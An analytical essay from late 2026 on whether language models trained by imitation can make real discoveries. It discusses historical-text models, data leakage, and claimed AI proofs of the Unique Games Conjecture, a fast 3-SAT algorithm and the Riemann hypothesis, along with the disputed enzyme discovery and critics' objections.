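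Sutskever's claim about generalisation is harder to test because he gave no measure of it. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 would be good evidence against the claim if developers could show that their models had not practised on similar games. But when Epoch AI tested models on its own research tasks, models with excellent benchmark scores fell well short of the standard expected of employees, which is the pattern Sutskever described. He also has a commercial reason to say that the field needs new ideas, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue ideas that he won't describe publicly.

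### How much came from scale

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study that made scaling laws famous. On December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

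Algorithmic progress means getting more out of the same computation through better network design, data or post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it makes training about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, two and a half years of progress are equivalent to a nearly hundredfold increase in computation, or one row of the table. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, which is consistent with Kaplan's statement.

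Kaplan's figure also suggests that the supply of text was not the main limit on those models. A run of 10²⁶ operations at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would use about 18 trillion tokens, a small fraction of the estimated stock. Developers often train a smaller model on more text, so the real number could be several times higher.

Pretraining still matters. Some of the algorithmic progress was in pretraining, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

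### Training only on the past

The most direct test of whether imitation limits what a model can discover is to train one on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature* (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*). A model with only the knowledge people had in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

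The date is well chosen because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had developed the tensor calculus he would need. The missing step was to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the equations that link it to matter. A proposed theory could also be partly checked against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounts for that amount.

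Researchers can't run the test by telling a modern model to forget what it knows. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which an open model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. It was right 87% of the time when the theories had their usual names. When the researchers renamed everything and kept the statistics on how well each theory fitted, it was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The exception was relativity, which the model still picked every time, apparently because it recognised the algebra.

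Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained the 13-billion-parameter talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It was the largest such model they knew of. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They also compared several of these models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) on which guessing would score about 25%.

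| Base model | Parameters | Text ends | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The comparison is a little unfair to talkie because some questions assume modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues trained a matching model on modern web text with the same amount of computation, and removing those questions roughly halved the gap between the two models.

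The attempts at discovery have mostly failed. 张 describes Machina Mirabilis, which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla described observations such as the photoelectric effect to the model, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein develop general relativity. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, an idea close to light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and most of its answers only sounded like physics. Newton had also described light as a stream of particles, so the model may have drawn partly on his theory. A later version, *GPT-1905*, adds text up to 1905, including Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron.

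Levine and colleagues tried a less ambitious test. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, these models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though the larger ones did slightly better than the smaller ones. Every correct answer was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the example was a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This was a sensible use of an inverse operation in an unfamiliar notation, but far from an invention.

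### Keeping the future out

A success would be convincing only if the answer was not in the training text, and it is hard to keep later information out of old text. Libraries record wrong dates, and later editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. An earlier version of talkie could name Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

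Levine and colleagues found that text from ordinary scanning software gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of text that people had transcribed, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern AI systems transcribe more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts. The later stages of training are another source of leaks. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and after this training one early version wrote in the style of internet lists.

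Luo and colleagues went further to prevent this. They built their own tokeniser from the old text, so that its vocabulary wasn't modern either. In instruction training, the model's answers could use only words from a source document published before 1913, plus a short list of common function words. In their tests, the model found descriptions of historical events more surprising when the events came after the cutoff, whereas a modern model showed little change. They concede that some leakage probably remains, and an average measure like this would not reveal a single leaked passage, such as a footnote about curved space.

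A failure is also hard to interpret at the present scale. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, some 5,000 times fewer than 10²⁶. TypewriterLM scores barely above chance on the harder school questions. No theory of learning predicts that a model this weak would find general relativity, so its failure is almost no evidence of a cap on imitation. Its training data was also poorly suited to the task. Only 0.13% of its corpus comes from the Royal Society's scientific papers, and the whole corpus is in English, while Einstein published in German and a standard account of tensor calculus from 1900 was in French.

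Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. This would be a much better test, but it still wouldn't test what the leading systems of 2026 could do. Those systems were also trained with reinforcement learning, and a historical model could be too, using mathematics problems from the period, without seeing any later physics. Even a perfect imitator of the physicists of 1911 would very rarely find general relativity, because almost none of them did. The experiment would need a great many attempts and a way to pick out the good ones, and a judge who already knows the answer may read too much into a vague hint.

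A modern twin would be a useful control. Researchers could explain general relativity to both models and ask them to work out Mercury's orbit. If neither could do it, their failure to invent the theory would be due to being weak at physics in general. If the historical model could follow the theory but never proposed it in many thousands of attempts, the case for a cap would be much stronger.

Leakage is less of a problem in an invented world. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests testing whether AI systems can find simple theories in artificial worlds with hidden laws. 张 describes a related experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues, who gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but when the researchers looked for the law behind its predictions, they found a different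 wrong one for each system. The result shows that a model can learn to make predictions without learning the underlying theory. But this model was a specialised predictor of orbits, so the result doesn't show that a language model with reasoning and tools would fail in the same way.

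## What the AI discoveries of 2026 show about new reasoning

Giving models open problems is a better test of discovery than training models on old text. Open problems have no published solution that could leak into the training data, and by autumn 2026 the leading systems could solve some that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Three of the four results below are proofs, which a computer can check step by step. The fourth comes from biology, where checking is slower and people still dispute how independent the discovery was.

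### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that a certain kind of puzzle is extremely hard to solve even approximately. Each variable takes one of k values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the other. Suppose the values run from 0 to 9, starting again at 0 after 9, and the constraints are y = x + 3, z = y + 4 and z = x + 5. The first two give z = x + 7, which contradicts the third, so at most two of the three can hold.

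When some assignment satisfies every constraint, finding it is easy, because a choice of x fixes everything linked to it. The conjecture is about puzzles that are nearly satisfiable. For any small ε, it says, there is a number of values k for which two kinds of puzzle are NP-hard to tell apart: those where some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints, and those where no assignment satisfies more than ε. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.)

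The conjecture matters because it implies that many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate beyond a certain point. One such problem is splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s, based on semidefinite programming, guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

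OpenAI released a Unique Games proof on October 6, 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), counts it among 372 results the company published that day, and it came with a certificate that Lean can check. Human researchers had also been working on the problem. When rumours of the proof reached the field in September, three of them rushed to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

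OpenAI has said little about what its staff contributed. It lists itself as the author of such papers, and a spokesperson told Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* that one of them was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes Quanta's reporting that most of the October results came from a single prompt, but it doesn't specify whether the claimed Riemann proof was one of them.

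Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the paper the night it was released. Her husband, Aaronson, published her text messages, in which she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

A code here is a way of writing a variable's value as a long string, so that a test can detect a false string by reading very few positions. The best-known example is the long code. For a variable with k possible values, it lists every possible row of k zeros and ones, and encodes the third value, for instance, by recording the third bit of each row. With ten possible values, the string has 1,024 bits. A noise test picks a row at random, flips each of its bits with a small probability, and compares the string's entries for the original and changed rows. If the chance of a flip is 1%, a correct string passes 99% of the time.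 When the rows are long, a string that records the most common bit in each row passes only about 94% of the time.

Moshkovitz says that the new code is a strange recursive construction, different from both the long code and the more compact short code. This makes the proof the clearest case among the four of a new object. But specialists already knew that a code with a noise test could be useful in such a proof, so in Boden's terms the new code is closer to exploration than to transformation. Moshkovitz also suspects that a proof with a more natural code may exist. These were first impressions, and a closer reading could change them.

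But she found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from AI. It invokes earlier work without explaining why that work applies despite known impossibility results, and many of its citations are irrelevant. To find out how reliably the new test accepts correct strings and rejects false ones, she asked OpenAI's Astra, which assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper.

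### An algorithm that experts did not expect

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. A condition might be "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster algorithms, but under the hypothesis every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero.

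Refuting the exponential time hypothesis requires finding an algorithm for 3-SAT whose exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute it, but would still need 2^100 steps for 10,000 variables, which is far too many to be practical. A refutation therefore need not make 3-SAT easy, and whether P equals NP remains open.

OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26, with a Lean proof. Anthropic then posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This is only indirect evidence that the key idea used concepts complexity theorists already had.

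The result bears on imitation because a faithful imitator of complexity theorists would usually assume that the hypothesis is true, as many papers in the field do. Other AI results also went against expert opinion. In 2007, Aaronson and a colleague posed a question about quantum computers, and the answer in the October release was the opposite of what most people in the field expected.

Matrix multiplication is another example. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps, where ω is 3 for the method taught in school. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the best possible ω was 2. In November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had doubted the common view, so doubt about it did not begin with the model. But these systems can evidently reach conclusions that differ from the most common opinion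 in their training text.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a rough explanation in terms of primes. If each whole number x had an independent 1/ln x chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million, and the actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis is that this gap, for primes up to n, never grows much faster than the square root of n. For n equal to a million, the gap is 129 and the square root is 1,000.

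AI systems had already made progress on related questions. Scientific American reported that in an earlier project on how many of the zeros lie on the line, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself check the work. By Anthropic's account, the person running the project did little except send encouragement. The Fields medallist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis itself. Another AI proof then showed that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line.

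In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador recalls that in October the mathematician Terence Tao still thought the full Riemann hypothesis was beyond AI and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Five weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains Alpöge's announcement in plain terms. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which used repeated zeros to settle a similar question about curves over finite number systems. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times at every solution of some equation, the equation has at most 100 solutions. A zero repeats when the polynomial's derivative is also zero there, but there is no obvious way to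 differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of getting around this by using a long chain of theta lifts, in which each lift has the effect of another repetition. A theta lift is an established tool that turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is 1,000,000.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the rest of the argument. The chain of lifts and other modern tools give an upper limit on certain sums over primes, and the limit holds throughout ranges as far out as anyone likes. If a zero had a real part above 1/2, the sums would exceed the limit in one of those ranges, so no such zero exists. The zeros also come in mirror pairs, so a zero with real part 0.4 would need a partner with real part 0.6. This rules out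 zeros with real part below 1/2 as well. Number theorists understand these last two steps well, so the difficulty is in proving the limit.

Most of the proof's ingredients were already known. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Zador compared five Lean proofs and found that this one had steps in 12 of 35 fields of mathematics, more than any of the others. It also had the largest share of links between fields, at 29%.

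Zador's map is rough, since he isn't a mathematician and software sorted the files into fields based on the names of the files and the results in them. The map also couldn't have revealed a new field, because every file had to go into one of the 35 existing ones.

Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. The evidence so far fits the second better. If that holds up, recombination was enough to settle the most famous problem in mathematics, and we can't tell much about how far a model can go by calling its work "only recombination".

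Zador likens the approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by brute force. But Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, while Claude went through 650 failed ideas in the entire earlier zeta project. A search with so few attempts succeeds only if the system is good at choosing what to try.

Quanta Magazine reports that this result, unlike other recent AI results, appears to have needed the expertise of Alpöge, the mathematician guiding Claude. Alpöge says he worked out which simpler problem to imitate and steered Claude towards the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also says he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument.

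Alpöge's account is the main evidence for who contributed what, and the Lean code can't confirm it. He works for Anthropic and made the announcement the day after the company's stock-market debut, though he rejects the cynical explanation for the timing. The transcripts of his work with Claude would be better evidence.

The theorem doesn't depend on his word, because others have checked the proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Volunteers had compiled the code and used two separate tools to confirm that it proved the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several independent programs also accepted the proof, which matters because past bugs in Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot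 accept a false proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also found no errors when he ran his own checks, one of which covered 1,484,729 definitions and results (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

### An enzyme system and a dispute over independence

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. If every agent ran the whole time, their searching adds up to more than two years. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do.

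Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

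An open problem is therefore less secure against leaks than it seems, because someone may have solved it without publishing. If Anthropic is right, two groups found the same thing independently, as often happens in science. The agents would then have matched a specialist team in less than a day, without going beyond it. If people directed the agents towards the right part of the databases, they supplied some of the judgement. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the instructions it gave the agents.

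The discovery came from a large search for something similar to a known system, so it was a new natural object, not a new scientific concept. There was also no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to verify the result. A database can show that a set of genes exists, but biologists need experiments to find out what the genes do.

### Does science need a new language?

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argues that scientists have to invent new language for problems nobody foresaw, and that only members of a scientific community can do this. His first example is BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON received data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide what to look for and what counted as a result.

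Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries, including some that people never could, in closed domains such as mathematics, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed. He also calls molecular biology "hypernormal" science, because it mostly explores a domain whose basic entities and relationships scientists no longer argue about. The three proofs and the enzyme search are therefore consistent with his view.

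His stronger claim, that AI can never make a genuine scientific discovery without taking part in a scientific community, is harder to defend. AI systems seem able to invent notation. The Unique Games proof contains a code that had no name, and GPT-6 Astra made up its own shorthand while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. Getting other people to understand and adopt a new idea is a separate problem, and Moshkovitz's complaints suggest that the October system was bad at it.

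But that is a weakness in how current models communicate, and it could improve. Models also have some contact with scientists, since Alpöge worked with Claude for months. A fairer test of Collins's view would be in a field where researchers still disagree about which measurements to trust. If a model proposed a new way to describe the data there and the researchers adopted it, that would be evidence against his claim.

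### Proofs that people cannot yet explain

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, which the Riemann code does not do. For most of history, they argue, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could share a proof, and a reader could in principle check it without trusting anyone.

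They are right about the present state of the proof. Someone who read one line of it every second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading expert on formal proofs, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". This is an objection to the value of the result, and perhaps to calling it a "proof", but it gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis follows from the axioms or that the system found a route people had missed.

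A second manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis shows that a proof can be readable to mathematicians and still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted the mathematician Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof, which was written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The argument also rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

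| Result | Correct? | What was new? | Could people explain it by early December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | Yes | A code of a known general kind | Only first impressions from October |
| Faster algorithm for 3-SAT | Yes | The algorithm | Simpler proofs appeared within days |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | A new use of known tools, as far as anyone can tell | Partly |
| Enzyme system | Function unknown in October | Disputed | Not its function |
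| Masullo's draft | No | | Yes, well enough to find the fault |

Tao has argued that mathematicians should care less about being first and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing. McBurnett quotes him as saying that the most valuable part comes when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". According to Torres, Tao ranked three results announced on November 20 by how well people had digested them, and put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean.

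By November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the 17 million lines as 300,000 readable ones, or 76,000 in a compact edition. Alpöge had written that the prose version was more than 250,000 pages long, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he expected most of it to be unnecessary. Much of the proof's obscurity therefore came from a hasty first draft and need not be permanent.

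The hardest part of the proof remains unexplained. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre when the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on December 1, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

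A proof can be new and still hard to understand, but people need some understanding of it to judge how new it is. So far, the steps that mathematicians can explain are mostly ones they already knew. They may yet find a new concept in the central bound, or find that it combines old ones in an intricate way. They can't rely on AI to settle the question, since Tao calls its record on exposition "decidedly mixed" and says that it tends to dwell on trivial points and say too little about the interesting ones.

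### What follows for the argument from imitation

These proofs refute the claim that a system built on a language model cannot exceed human work. Specialists had tried to settle the Unique Games Conjecture for more than 20 years and the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160. Alpöge's guidance makes the Riemann proof weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, but Anthropic reports that Claude found the 3-SAT algorithm without such help.

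The leading models had gone through reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, their developers could pay for very large searches, and Lean could reject any proof with a gap in it. The proofs therefore don't show that pretraining alone is enough. They are consistent with Sutton's account, because reinforcement learning, search and Lean together provide the variation, evaluation and retention that he says discovery needs.

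Pretraining must have contributed a great deal, because few people know all the fields that the Riemann proof draws on. How much it contributed is unknown, because OpenAI and Anthropic have released proofs and code but no comparisons that remove one part of the system at a time. A base model with the same search and access to Lean might have found some of these proofs or none.

The companies also chose which results to publish. The 372 results of October would be stronger evidence of ability if OpenAI's system had attempted 500 problems than if it had attempted 50,000. Exact checking clearly matters, at least for reliability. Aaronson noted in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been wrong. Most research has no equivalent of Lean, and the best models of November still fell short on Epoch AI's own research tasks.
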